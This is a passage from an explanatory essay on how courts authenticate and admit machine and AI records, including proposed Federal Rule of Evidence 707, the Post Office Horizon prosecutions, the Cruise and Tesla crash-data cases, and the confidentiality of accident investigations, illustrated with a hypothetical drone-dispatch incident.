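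None of this establishes that the contents are reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, notes that the other side can still object that information certified under Rule 902(13) is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability by mentioning accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses a 2025 committee memo that criticised the rule for this but warned that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

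Cryptography mainly helps show that a record is authentic. A Vermont statute presumes that a record properly verified through a blockchain is authentic, but the presumption does not extend to the truth of the record's contents. EU law similarly presumes that a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by an officially approved provider, gives the right time and that the data has not changed since.

Different rules may also apply to different parts of one action record. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The federal rules count only statements by a person, so the gateway's automatic entry for a route command would usually not be hearsay. Okafor's approval could be, but courts generally admit routine business records even when they are hearsay. An account written after an accident is less likely to count as a routine record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*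 (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as one because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rules of evidence have a gap when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires proof that the method is reliable. But the law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 tests to such evidence.

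The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term, read literally, would include a computer printout, and most commenters thought it too broad. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

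The redraft is far from becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to put it forward, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above it sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Some commenters had said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

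If the redraft became law, most of D-17's action record would probably be unaffected, because the entry for a route command is not an expert opinion. The dispatcher's forecast of 24% charge is a prediction, but a party could use it without proving it reliable if the aim was only to show that the dispatcher had made it. If the company offered an AI-written summary concluding that the wind had caused the landing, however, the rule would apply in full.

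An audit trail could also help a party pass the Rule 707 test. Under the rule's draft note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is holding in reserve a second draft rule for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. A challenger would have to produce evidence of fabrication, not just allege it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A checkpoint from before the dispute began would be strong evidence that a challenged log was authentic.

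### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, found it impractical, and the older presumption about mechanical instruments took its place. The argument for the presumption is that courts would struggle if every till receipt and breath test needed an expert.

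Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, shows how badly the presumption can fail. The system reported shortfalls in branch accounts, and from 1999 to 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly in prosecutions by the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

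Fujitsu calculated a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, when it archived each Horizon audit file, and recalculated it on retrieval. A match showed that the file had not changed in the archive. The check could not detect a false figure that a bug had produced before the file was archived.

A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence held by the other side. Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress who was jailed in 2010, repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the later civil case. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages them. This seems a fair compromise, because a well-run organisation already has those documents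 and breath-test evidence would still not need an expert. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025.

An AI operator's equivalent of the error log is its hazard register and the list of mismatches between its two logs. A court that saw D-17's intact hash chain but not the 499 other reroutes based on old battery readings would think the operation had fewer problems than it did.

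### Cruise: the data was right and the report was not

On 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so that entry in the car's data was authentic but false.

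The rest of the data showed the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next morning. Staff played a video at the meetings without explaining what it showed, but connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's first written reports to the road safety agency, NHTSA, left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had not shown it the full footage.

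Under a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. Better logging would have made no difference, because the data already contained what the form left out. A rule requiring the original video to accompany the first report might have prevented the omission.

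### Benavides v. Tesla: who holds the only copy

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

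According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes, then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs found traces of the upload on a copy of the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. The company said it had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

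In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla that October for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber's brief supporting Tesla concerns product-liability duties and punitive damages, so the appeal may not produce a ruling about the data.

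A checkpoint would have helped more here than in the Cruise case. If the car had sent the hash of its upload to an outside body, the plaintiffs could have proved on the first day that the file had existed. They would still have needed a copy, so a vehicle should keep its own until someone other than the manufacturer has one.

### Confidential investigations

The Cruise and Tesla cases strongly support disclosure. Both companies knew or held more than outsiders could see, and it took regulators to bring this out at Cruise and determined plaintiffs to do so at Tesla. Victims cannot prove negligence without evidence, and a confidentiality rule meant to protect frightened employees can end up protecting their employer.

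The argument for keeping witness accounts secret is that it helps prevent later accidents. If Okafor's account of that afternoon could be used in a prosecution, a lawyer would advise Okafor not to give one. The investigators' report would then omit the most useful fact, and other companies would keep using the same prompt. It is hard to measure how many people would stay silent, but few investigators doubt that some would.

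Courts have been able to release recordings from an investigation while protecting statements made to investigators. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham airshow in 2015 and killed 11 people, police asked the UK's air accident investigators for their evidence. The High Court released film from cockpit cameras but not what the pilot had told investigators, because disclosing the interviews would discourage others from speaking candidly. US law similarly bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual reports.

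On that basis, D-17's route command, battery reading and model inputs should be available to a court, and Okafor's interview should normally stay confidential. The dispatcher's reasoning trace should be treated like the machine records, since no employee's candour depends on keeping it secret. Console audio is harder to classify because a machine recorded it, but it contains the voices of people at work. EU law lets a court release cockpit recordings if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations, and a similar test would suit control-room audio. The drone company can store interviews and logs separately from the first day, so that an order to disclose one does not expose the other.
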